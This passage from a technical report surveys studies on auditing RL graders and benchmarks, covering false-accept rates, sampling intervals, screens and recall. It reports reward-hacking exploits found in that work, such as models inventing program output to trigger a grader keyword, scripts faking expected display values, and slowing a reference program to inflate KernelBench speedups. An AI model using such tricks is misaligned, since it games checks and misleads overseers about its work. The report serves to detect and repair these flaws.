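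The model then produces the same first response in both cases, the grader gives it the same reward, and the training procedure makes the same update. Every later step therefore matches too, so the two training records are identical, including every reward, model parameter and gradient. Any alarm that uses only the record behaves the same way in both cases, so its chance of detecting false accepts equals its chance of raising a false alarm.

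Knowing that some accepted responses are false accepts does not reveal which ones they are. For any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and false accepts, swapping the two labels gives another version that also contains false accepts and fits the record. A method that labels a response correctly in one version therefore labels it wrongly in the other, so its chance of error is 50% or more in at least one version.

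The same swap shows that no automatic remedy is guaranteed to work. If an adjustment to training makes false accepts rarer in one version, it makes correct responses rarer in the other. Moya and colleagues apply this result to common safeguards such as penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. Such a penalty limits how much the model changes but does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

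### What labels on a sample of responses can add

In the same paper, an "audit" is a true label for a single accepted response, marking it correct or incorrect. This is much narrower than reviewing a task, since one task review may explain many false accepts.

Moya and colleagues tested such labels on a language model. Each prompt gave six digits, all ones and twos, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer had 12 digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one error before it, so copying the hint produced a false accept. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the grader would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses per round.

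On average over five runs, plain GRPO raised acceptance on test prompts from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers then repeated the training with a correction. They used the labelled responses to estimate which change to the model would make false accepts more likely, and pushed the model in the opposite direction. They also removed any part of the correction that would change overall acceptance.

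| Training method | Average labels per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, all accepted responses audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The first two rows differ by half a point in acceptance and by 95 points in correctness, so someone who looked only at the final reward could not have told which model was almost entirely correct and which was almost entirely wrong.

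A quarter of the labels was nearly enough because the researchers chose responses at random and gave each false accept they found a weight of four, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. In a simulation with a small neural network, they instead audited a fixed set of responses without weighting, and false accepts remained common when the set covered only a small part of them.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on a toy digit task. A program supplied error-free labels, whereas human reviewers miss flaws and raise false alarms. The hack was also easy to find, since every prompt contained it and the model had already practised it. Auditing half the responses gave 93.9% correctness, less than auditing a quarter, so small differences in the results mean little. A simpler correction that did not protect acceptance finished slightly higher, at 98.4% with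 full auditing, but learned more slowly. Because the researchers chose responses at random, the experiment does not show whether choosing them by unusual reward would work better.

### What makes an unusual reward informative

The proofs rule out a method that works no matter which responses are correct, but they leave open one that relies on what an auditor already knows about the task. As Moya and colleagues state, knowing what the task requires can eliminate the alternatives on which the proofs depend.

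The best honest score is one example of such knowledge. The repeated score in Zarov and colleagues' WebAssembly environment was clear evidence of a problem because a program that only printed "error" earned exactly that score. Expected difficulty can serve the same purpose, since a reward of 0.95 is unremarkable on an easy exercise but suspicious on a problem that strong models and experts rarely solve. When auditors know neither the best honest score nor the expected difficulty, a trusted second grader can check some of the accepted responses.

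Triage also compares tasks with one another, while the proofs consider one grader under different assumptions about what is true. In a real pool of tasks, graders that accept wrong work may tend to give higher rewards than sound graders, but a team can learn whether they do only by reviewing some of that pool's tasks.

Suppose a random sample of reviews suggests that 40% of flawed tasks, but only 4% of sound ones, earn far more reward than expected for their difficulty. In the pool of 10,000 tasks, 390 of them flawed, this sign would mark 156 flawed tasks and about 384 sound ones. About 29% of the marked tasks would be flawed, compared with 3.9% of the whole pool. If the sign were equally common among flawed and sound tasks, marked tasks would be no more likely to be flawed than tasks chosen at random.

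An unusually low reward is just as ambiguous. If the model never earns any reward on a task, the task may be too hard for it, or the grader may be rejecting every correct solution. Running a known correct solution through the grader can often distinguish the two, because rejecting that solution would be a grader error.

### Using disagreement with stronger graders to rank tasks

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a second set of graders on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. During training, one language model checked each answer against these criteria. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

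The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at newly earned credit, meaning criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They then measured how much of that credit the whole panel refused:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria, where *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if its credit is new, and *J* is 1 if all three judges refuse that credit. Counting only new credit separates what the model is currently learning from mistakes the grader already made on the starting model.

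| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, judged by the panel's majority. Those percentages count all judgements, not just new credit, so the comparison is rough, but a pre-training check would have given little warning of what followed. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the panel's verdict. The model trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

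A team could calculate the same measure for each task and review the tasks with the most refused credit first. Suppose task D's average score rises from 20% to 90% and the panel refuses 5% of the new credit, while task E's score rises from 20% to 60% and the panel refuses 70%. The refused credit is 3.5 points for D and 28 points for E. E is the better candidate for review, even though ranking by reward alone would put D first.

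Mahmoud and colleagues calculated one rate per subject, from 300 questions each, rather than one per task. They did not test whether ranking tasks by this rate helps reviewers find more flaws. With only a few rollouts per task, a task's rate would often be high or low by chance. Calls to strong models also cost money, although the formula requires the panel's verdict only on new credit.

The panel can also be wrong. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. They may also make the same errors, since nine frontier judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information in a study by Kohli, summarised by Gupta and Joshi. The most common grading error in Mahmoud's experiment was giving full credit to a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The strong training grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as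 the weak one, but they were of the same kinds and in similar proportions. If every judge on the panel makes such a mistake too, the disagreement disappears and the task looks sound.

Disagreement between graders also doesn't reveal flaws in the rubric they share. Gupta and Joshi found that even after a model was trained with the strong grader, judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. To find a flawed rubric, a team has to compare some answers without using the rubric.

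Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no second grader. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's reward peaked at or near the end. The model's own reading of the rubric tracked quality in these runs, but nothing guarantees that it will in others. The signal helps a team decide when to stop training, but it doesn't help them choose which tasks to review.

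### Why random errors are usually less urgent

A team that finds several suspect graders still has to decide which errors to investigate first. For errors that strike at random, a simple formula from the work that Gupta and Joshi survey describes the effect on learning. If *a* is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong response and *r* is the chance that it rejects a correct one, the strength of the training signal is multiplied by:

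$$J = 1-a-r$$

This *J* is unrelated to the panel's verdict above. If both error rates are 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength. At 50% each, no signal remains, and above 50% training favours wrong answers. Random errors can therefore produce odd rewards without harming training much. For example, a grader that randomly accepts a fifth of wrong responses gives an average reward of 0.2 to a model that always fails.

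The formula fits some experiments better than others. It cannot explain why the model mentioned earlier withstood flipped rewards on 40% of questions (*J* = 0.2) while another collapsed at 30% (*J* = 0.4). In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 without errors. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

The effect of random flips also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi report that they lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. Those researchers trained for a fixed time, penalised drift from the starting model and did not use the usual limit on the size of updates. Random errors can therefore do harm, but reviewing one task at a time is a slow way to deal with them.

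### Which false accepts a model learns to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random grader errors with systematic ones, which depend on what a response contains. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check, and added one chosen error at a time to the grader. Training lasted 500 steps of 256 rollouts each. With an error-free grader, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

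| Error added to the grader | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones at random, at a rate of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
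| Accepts close answers on only one side of the right one | Worse than accepting both sides, with collapse in some cases |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

The last two accuracies come from Gupta and Joshi, and the last row is the "python" experiment mentioned earlier. The two words had different effects because a model can open with "Certainly" and still solve the sum, but to include "python", the models learned to write something like a program and then invent its output. In the example above, the invented answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637.

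A grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accepting close answers only above or only below the correct value creates fewer errors than accepting them on both sides, but it did more harm because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. When the grader accepted close answers on both sides, it was passing nearly every wrong response by about step 50. After that, almost every rollout earned the full reward, so the model had little left to learn from. On a reward chart, this would look like a task the model had mastered quickly.

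Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfectly accurate grader would give to responses containing a certain pattern. In the earlier example of eight rollouts of the duration task, only the thorough rewrite was correct, so an accurate grader would have given each of the two shortcuts an advantage of −0.38. The shortcut appears in a quarter of the rollouts and leads away from correct work.

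The researchers tested many short phrases as triggers for false accepts. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. Common phrases with a positive advantage usually made accuracy level off early, and rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear. Gupta and Joshi add that a false accept that worked only half the time was not worth learning. The triage score should therefore assign the greatest harm to a false accept that works every time, already appears in many rollouts and draws the model away from correct solutions. Estimating these quantities requires trusted labels on some rollouts, not just reward.

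Real false accepts do not always get worse during training. In an experiment by Zhang that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak programming tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems did not change and the false accepts did not spread over 800 steps. Wrong reference answers can do gradual damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with the model's own mistakes, average accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Prevalence is more useful to measure for errors like these, because the damage grows with the number of faulty tasks.

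Systematic false rejects are often less urgent because models can learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead repeated English words until the language detector no longer recognised the response as English. The exception is a grader that rejects every answer in a subject, because the model then has nothing to learn from.

Occasional use of a trusted grader did not remove the false accepts. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step mostly restored progress where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the model also kept producing the pattern that triggered the false accepts, alongside correct work. Repairing the grader removes the incentive to produce it. These results all come from arithmetic tasks with artificial grader errors, so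 the order of priority is more reliable than the exact numbers.

### Testing graders with answers known to be wrong

A team can also look for false accepts before training by giving the grader answers known to be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) used an automated form of this check, called fuzzing, to compare deliberately faulty graders with stricter versions. The faulty graders accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% in programming. The stricter graders accepted none of them. Because Ray designed both the faults and the test cases, these rates do not show how common such faults are in practice.

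A simple search that kept and altered high-reward answers earned an average reward of 0.967 from the faulty mathematics grader, but the strict grader accepted only 15.4% of the resulting answers. When the search used the strict grader, it earned 0.762. Without this comparison, the higher reward would have looked like better performance. Ray did not train a language model, and the search drew on a fixed set of answer templates that included the exploits.

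Ray also tested three existing tools. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that the study counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether they are false accepts depends on what the instructions require. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could read fewer formats. The data checker jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not read any of them, so this result does not show that it can detect wrong calls. A fuzzing report should therefore include correct answers and count unreadable ones separately.

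In programming, ignoring text that a program merely printed reduced false accepts from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests removed the rest.

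## Audits that review a sample of tasks

In June 2026, Rajan tested how often existing graders accept wrong work in two public sets of programming tasks. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote wrong solutions as patches (changes to a project's code), and a program ran the tests on each patch in the task's own environment. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one wrong patch passed.

The larger of the two samples came from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan started with 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and dropped one because of a problem with its reference solution. Of the remaining 49, 14 accepted a wrong patch, or 28.6% (Rajan gives 28.5%). The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 18% to 42%.

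### How Rajan's tasks entered the sample

The interval applies to the whole benchmark only if the 49 tasks are a random sample of it. According to Rajan's list of limitations, all 49 came from just two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Six of the hackable tasks come from astropy, an astronomy library, and eight from Django, a web framework, but these counts are not evidence that flaws cluster in a few projects, because the sample included no tasks from the other ten.

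Astropy and Django are also the first two projects in alphabetical order, and the five Django tasks that Rajan names have numbers between 11066 and 11451, so the sample may have come from the top of a sorted list. Rajan gives a random seed for the other sample but no selection method for this one. The rate in the other ten projects could be much higher or lower than 28.6%.

Even as an estimate for similar projects, the interval is probably too narrow. If each project supplied about 25 tasks and the correlation between flaws in the same project is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 49 tasks then give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 12% to 54%. This calculation still assumes that the two projects are a random sample.

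The other sample came from R2E-Gym, a collection of environments for training programming agents. Rajan drew 20 tasks at random from a subset of 4,578, and they covered six projects. One task failed because of an error in calling the model, and in three others the patch did not apply. Of the 16 tasks with a decisive result, four accepted a wrong patch, a rate of 25% with an interval of 10% to 49%. Depending on the four missing results, the rate among the original 20 could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. The sample is tiny, but it is a sounder basis for estimating the rate in its own pool because it was drawn at random.

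Running the tests proves that a patch passes but not that it is wrong. Rajan's definition of a hackable task doesn't require a separate check that the patch is wrong, so a harmless patch could count as an exploit. The model may also have missed wrong patches that would have passed, which is why Rajan describes the SWE-bench figure as "at least" 28.5%.

### Whether models score higher on hackable tasks

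A task can accept wrong patches without any model ever submitting one, so Rajan looked for an effect on real scores by comparing 134 model submissions on the 14 hackable tasks and the 35 others. The submissions' pass rates were 25.6 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks. The gap fell to 14.1 points (95% interval 11.8 to 16.5) when comparing only tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult. The gap favoured the hackable tasks in 123 of the 134 submissions.

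In this sample, the hackable tasks were easier to pass than their difficulty ratings would suggest. Wrong patches that passed could explain this, but the comparison uses only pass or fail results and does not examine the patches. Another possible explanation is that a small, simple fix may be easy to get right and may also come with few tests. Matching tasks by difficulty removed almost half of the original gap, and more precise ratings might remove more of it.

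The narrow interval is also misleading, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. More submissions give a better measurement of the gap on those tasks, but they say little about whether it would appear on others. Suppose average pass rates vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 points, an assumed figure. The standard error of the gap is then:

$$35\sqrt{\frac{1}{14}+\frac{1}{35}} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

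A 95% interval would extend about 22 points either side of 14.1 and would include zero.

Examining the accepted patches gives more direct evidence. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the SWE-Gym training tasks, randomly sampled 300 patches that had passed the tests during reinforcement learning. It classified 87 as wrong, 97 as correct, and 116 as undetermined. The confirmed false-accept rate is 29% (interval 24% to 34%). If all the undetermined patches were wrong, the rate would be 68%, so the undetermined cases add far more uncertainty than the sampling does.

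### Runs that do the task and change something else

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested runs that do the requested work but also make an unrequested change, unlike wrong patches, which leave the requested work undone or incorrect. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena consists of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich read the graders' code, edited correct runs by hand and checked the stored data separately to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

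In one AppWorld task, the model has to request money from every coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run sends one of them twice. The grader matches requests to people without counting the requests, so it accepts the edited run.

In correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks, Abrich repeated the last action that changed stored data. The grader accepted 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of those, the repeated action made no additional change that a separate check could count, so Abrich did not treat them as errors. The other six were confirmed false accepts.

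Abrich edited WorkArena runs to fill in a form field that the task had not mentioned. The grader passed the edited run in all 36 comparisons that were complete and valid, while another 48 planned comparisons remained unresolved. A script on the page is meant to detect such changes, but its record usually disappears when submitting the form loads a new page. Calling the grader after every field led it to reject 16 of 24 edited runs, but it still passed all eight in which the extra field came last and was a text or reference field.

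Abrich designed the edits after finding places where the graders looked weak, and warns against using these counts to estimate prevalence. The tasks are also closely related. The 48 AppWorld tasks are three variants of each of 16 templates, and the six false accepts come from two of those templates. Across both benchmarks, all the variants received the same verdict in 107 of the 109 groups Abrich could compare.

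If the 16 templates had been a random sample, treating all 48 tasks as independent would give an interval of 6% to 25% for the rate of this kind of false accept. Counting two flawed templates out of 16 would give the same rate, 12.5%, but a wider interval of 4% to 36%.

The audit found faults that a developer can repair. A check on the number of new records, added to each affected template, rejected all six duplicates and accepted the correct runs. It is less clear how often a model would exploit the lack of this check. Of 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call, but all 29 failed the task anyway.

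### Samples of failed runs and filtered tasks

WorkArena looks quite different in an audit of rejected runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that graders had marked as failures. The sample was random, stratified by agent and, for desktop tasks, by application. It included 57 runs from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 23 or 24 from each of four other benchmarks, including WorkArena.

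Two language models read each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 23 of the 150 failures were classed as wrong (15.3%, with an interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had done the task in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other seven. In one of those seven, a blocked search engine stopped the agent from finding a restaurant.

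The sampling interval does not account for disagreement about the labels. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of failures judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one group of people. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false rejects instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

None of the 24 WorkArena failures was clearly misgraded, though one was unclear. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to about 12% among failures. The result is also consistent with Abrich's 36 false accepts, because Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures. A grader can reliably accept correct work and still miss unwanted changes.

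People can also sample complete tasks instead of verdicts, but each review may take much longer. *QUEST* (2026), which describes training research agents on synthetic tasks, reports a human audit of 200 randomly chosen tasks, half objective and half open-ended. An objective task could contain more than 100 grading criteria and 2,000 lines of grader code, and take over an hour to inspect.

Among the 100 open-ended tasks, reviewers found two with unclear instructions and four with faulty rubrics. The interval for rubric faults is about 2% to 10%. These tasks had already passed automated filters, so the results are weak evidence about the unfiltered pool. They were also meant for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded answers, so a faulty rubric would not directly set a reward.

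### Full sweeps of a pool

A full sweep tests every task in a pool, so it has no sampling error. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) report such a sweep of five benchmarks of command-line tasks. They told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each grader without doing the task. The models could read the instructions but not the grader's code. Another language model then separated hacks from legitimate solutions.

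The paper reports that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable. In one, a server needed a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An attacking model replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected values.

The denominator counts some tasks twice. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the accompanying dataset, reports that the benchmarks overlap and contain 1,860 distinct tasks. Since the 323 hackable tasks contain no duplicates, the rate is closer to 17.4%. An earlier version of the dataset had 331 hackable tasks, so what counts as a hack also affects the result slightly.

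The count has no sampling error, but it may still be inexact because the attackers may have missed exploits and the judge may have mistaken honest solutions for hacks. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no mistakes. If those tasks were typical, up to about 6% of the 323 could still be wrong.

Other sweeps cover a single kind of flaw or part of a benchmark. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that 5,351 of 17,861 programming tasks gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks. It recommends sampling and a measure of uncertainty when developers cannot remove every flaw.

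For *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) chose nine benchmarks whose rules and data were available for inspection. In one, a set of tax questions, the reference program had omitted a rule, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. They caution that their selected findings are not an estimate of how common errors are.

### Why rates with different denominators cannot be averaged

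Four of these results lie between 28% and 30%, but they measure different things.

| Audit | Selection | Count | Denominator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | Two projects, method not given | 14 of 49 | Tasks | 18–42%, if random |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | Random sample | 4 of 16 | Decisive tasks | 10–49% |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | Random sample | 87 of 300 | Accepted patches | 24–34% |
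| Abrich, AppWorld | Selected templates and edits | 6 of 48 | Tasks | None for the pool |
| Dong and colleagues | Stratified random sample | 23 of 150 | Failed runs | 10–22% |
| *QUEST*, rubric faults | Random sample | 4 of 100 | Filtered open-ended tasks | 2–10% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Full sweep | 323 of 1,860 | Distinct tasks | No sampling error |
| *Arctic-SWE* | Full sweep | 5,351 of 17,861 | Tasks | No sampling error |
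| Zhu and colleagues | Full sweep of one section | 13 of 46 | Tasks | No sampling error |

The error rate among failed or accepted attempts depends on the model as well as the grader. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 20% of wrong work, and two models each make 1,000 attempts.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 500 | 900 |
| False rejects | 50 | 90 |
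| False accepts | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong verdicts among failures | 50 of 450 (11%) | 90 of 170 (53%) |
| Wrong verdicts among accepted attempts | 100 of 550 (18%) | 20 of 830 (2%) |
| Wrong verdicts among all attempts | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

The grader is the same in both columns, yet the error rate among failures is almost five times as high for the stronger model. If *c* is the share of attempts that are correct, *r* the chance of rejecting correct work and *a* the chance of accepting wrong work, the error rate among failures is:

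$$\frac{cr}{cr+(1-c)(1-a)}$$

As a model improves, it makes fewer wrong attempts, so correct attempts that the grader wrongly rejects make up a larger share of its failures. This is one reason to expect a high flaw rate in OpenAI's audit of tasks that o3 did not solve consistently.

For the stronger model, 11% of all verdicts are wrong. The error rate is 53% for failures, which are 17% of attempts, and 2% for accepted attempts, which are the other 83%. Weighting each rate by its share of attempts gives 9% + 2% = 11%, whereas a simple average would give about 28%. The published rates cannot be combined this way because they come from different models and tasks.

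The share of tasks that are hackable also doesn't measure how often the model exploits them. If 17.4% of tasks are hackable, every task is used equally, and the model exploits each hackable task in 5% of its attempts, hacks make up about 0.9% of all attempts. If the model learns to exploit those tasks every time, that figure rises to 17.4%, even though the tasks are the same.

### How search effort changes the rate

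Two audits with the same denominator can still report different rates because one involved a more thorough search. In Rajan's SWE-bench sample, the share of tasks found hackable rose from 18.4% after the first round of wrong patches to 28.6% after the third. R2E-Gym's 25% is therefore more fairly compared with the 18.4%, since its tasks also received only one round.

If a share *h* of tasks is hackable and each attempt has a chance *s* of exposing a hackable task, *k* independent attempts on every task find an average share of:

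$$h\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

If 30% of tasks are hackable and each attempt on a hackable task has a 60% chance of finding an exploit, one attempt per task finds exploits in 18% of all tasks, and three attempts find them in 28%. These numbers resemble Rajan's but are only an illustration. Rajan's later rounds used information from earlier failures, so they may have been more effective, and some exploits may be much harder to find than others.

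An attack's chance of passing can vary widely between tasks. In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked each of 77 command-line tasks three times and passed in 39.2% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, it would have passed about 78% of the tasks at least once. It passed only 55.8% because its successes tended to be on the same tasks. These figures count every pass, including the roughly one tenth that a judge considered honest solutions.

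The attacker's access to information also matters. On one task in KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, the grader compares the speed of a submission with that of a reference program. An attacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program to raise its score, and obtained a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code used this exploit.

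## Audits that screen every task by machine before people review

Many audits have two stages. First, a program or a language model examines every task in the pool and flags suspect ones. Then people review the flagged tasks to decide which are really flawed. The first stage, the screen, costs so little per task that it can cover a pool no team could read, but nobody reviews the tasks it passes.

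### Precision and recall

Suppose a screen flags 600 tasks in the earlier pool of 10,000, which contains 390 flawed tasks, and reviewers correctly find that 240 of the 600 are flawed. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are flawed, here 240/600, or 40%. Recall is the share of flawed tasks that the screen flags, here 240/390, or 62%. These two rates determine how much work the reviewers have and how many flaws they never see:

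$$\text{tasks to review} = \frac{\text{flawed tasks}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} \qquad \text{flawed tasks left} = \text{flawed tasks}\times(1-\text{recall})$$

At 40% precision, reviewers review 2.5 tasks on average for each flawed one they find. The 600 reviews take 1,200 hours at two hours each, and 150 flawed tasks remain in the pool.

A less strict screen might flag 1,500 tasks, of which 330 are flawed. Recall rises to 85% and 60 flawed tasks are missed, but precision falls to 22% and the reviews take 3,000 hours. The additional 900 reviews find 90 flawed tasks, a yield of 10%, still better than the 3.9% from random selection.

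Reviewers can calculate a screen's precision by checking the tasks it flags, but to calculate recall they also need to know how many flawed tasks it passed. *ReproBridge* (2026), which tests whether software agents can reproduce machine-learning research, shows why precision alone is not enough. Two people cross-checked all 818 run outcomes from eight randomly selected papers and found 39 invalid ones. One automated auditor, Codex, missed 8 of the 39, and another, Claude, missed 15. Each wrongly flagged 4 valid outcomes, so their precision was similar, at 89% and 86%. Someone who checked only the flagged outcomes would have rated the two auditors about equal, although Claude missed nearly twice as many invalid outcomes.

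### The 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter passed

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, software agents investigated each task several times, with access to its code and environment. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers per task formed their own view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and 249 tasks were judged broken. The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the first review and 87% by the second.

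The reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. Such tests cause false accepts, which a model can learn to exploit, so a training team that relied on the agents could have underestimated the problem.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The two reviews give 27.4% and 34.1%, but both percentages use all 731 tasks as the denominator and so count the other 445 as sound. OpenAI reports no human review of those 445, which leaves the filter's recall unknown. Using the engineers' count of 249, the possibilities include:

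| Flawed share of the 445 | Flawed tasks in the benchmark | Prevalence | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 249 | 34% | 100% |
| 5% | 271 | 37% | 92% |
| 20% | 338 | 46% | 74% |
| 40% | 427 | 58% | 58% |

The published results would be the same in every row. The overlap between the 200 and the 249 cannot show which row is correct either, because both reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

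Later work suggests that the first row is too optimistic. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired edition, for which 23 engineers resolved every flag on 200 tasks in 404 hours. That is about two hours per flagged task, as assumed in this report's examples. The project discarded 89 of these tasks, edited 68 and left 43 unchanged. A final review of the whole set then led to edits in another 340 tasks, including 116 changes to instructions. Many of those edits may be improvements rather than repairs, so 340 may overstate the number of tasks with missed flaws.

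The repaired edition still had weak tests. Rajan had a language model attack 100 sampled tasks once each, and 23 of the tasks accepted a wrong patch. If the sample was random, the 95% interval is about 16% to 32%. The project had already set aside 32 tasks for insufficient tests but had evidently missed others.

### Using a model's failures as the screen

A team can also flag the tasks that a capable model fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the February audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every reported problem.

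In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults. Many correct solutions to one task fail with an import error because its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another task's description covers one bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

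Both of the main categories produce false rejects, because the list is made up of a model's failures. To find false accepts, a team would have to look at tasks the model passes more often than expected for their difficulty.

A model's failures are also less useful for finding flawed tasks when the model has seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. A screen that flagged only the tasks this model failed would have missed this flawed task.

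### Attacking the grader as a screen

When a language model attacks a task's tests, each patch that passes still needs checking. In a November 2026 version of the study described earlier, Rajan added a second stage that ran each passing patch and the project's real fix on the same inputs. For three of the 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks flagged in June, the patch had passed only because the attacking model reproduced the real fix. That leaves 11 hackable tasks out of 49 (22.4%), so 79% of the original flags were correct.

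The attack's recall was much lower. A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, exposed 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, or 35 different tasks in all. The first attack therefore found at most 11 of the 35, or 31%. Comparison with a stronger screen can put an upper limit on a weaker screen's recall, but the stronger screen's own recall remains unknown.

Even the second stage can flag harmless differences, since two correct programs may behave differently on inputs that the task doesn't mention. In the three stronger runs, only 12, 11 and 9 of the tasks showed a difference on an input that the task described.

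Rajan made the same comparison on training data. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B had learned from recorded solutions that passed their tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Of 873 such solutions, 169 behaved differently from the reference on a case that the task described. A language model judged 60 of these to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others to be wrong as well. No person labelled any of the solutions. Both models judged 6.4% of the 873 accepted solutions to be wrong, and at least one model judged 10.5% to be wrong.

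### Language models that inspect the whole task

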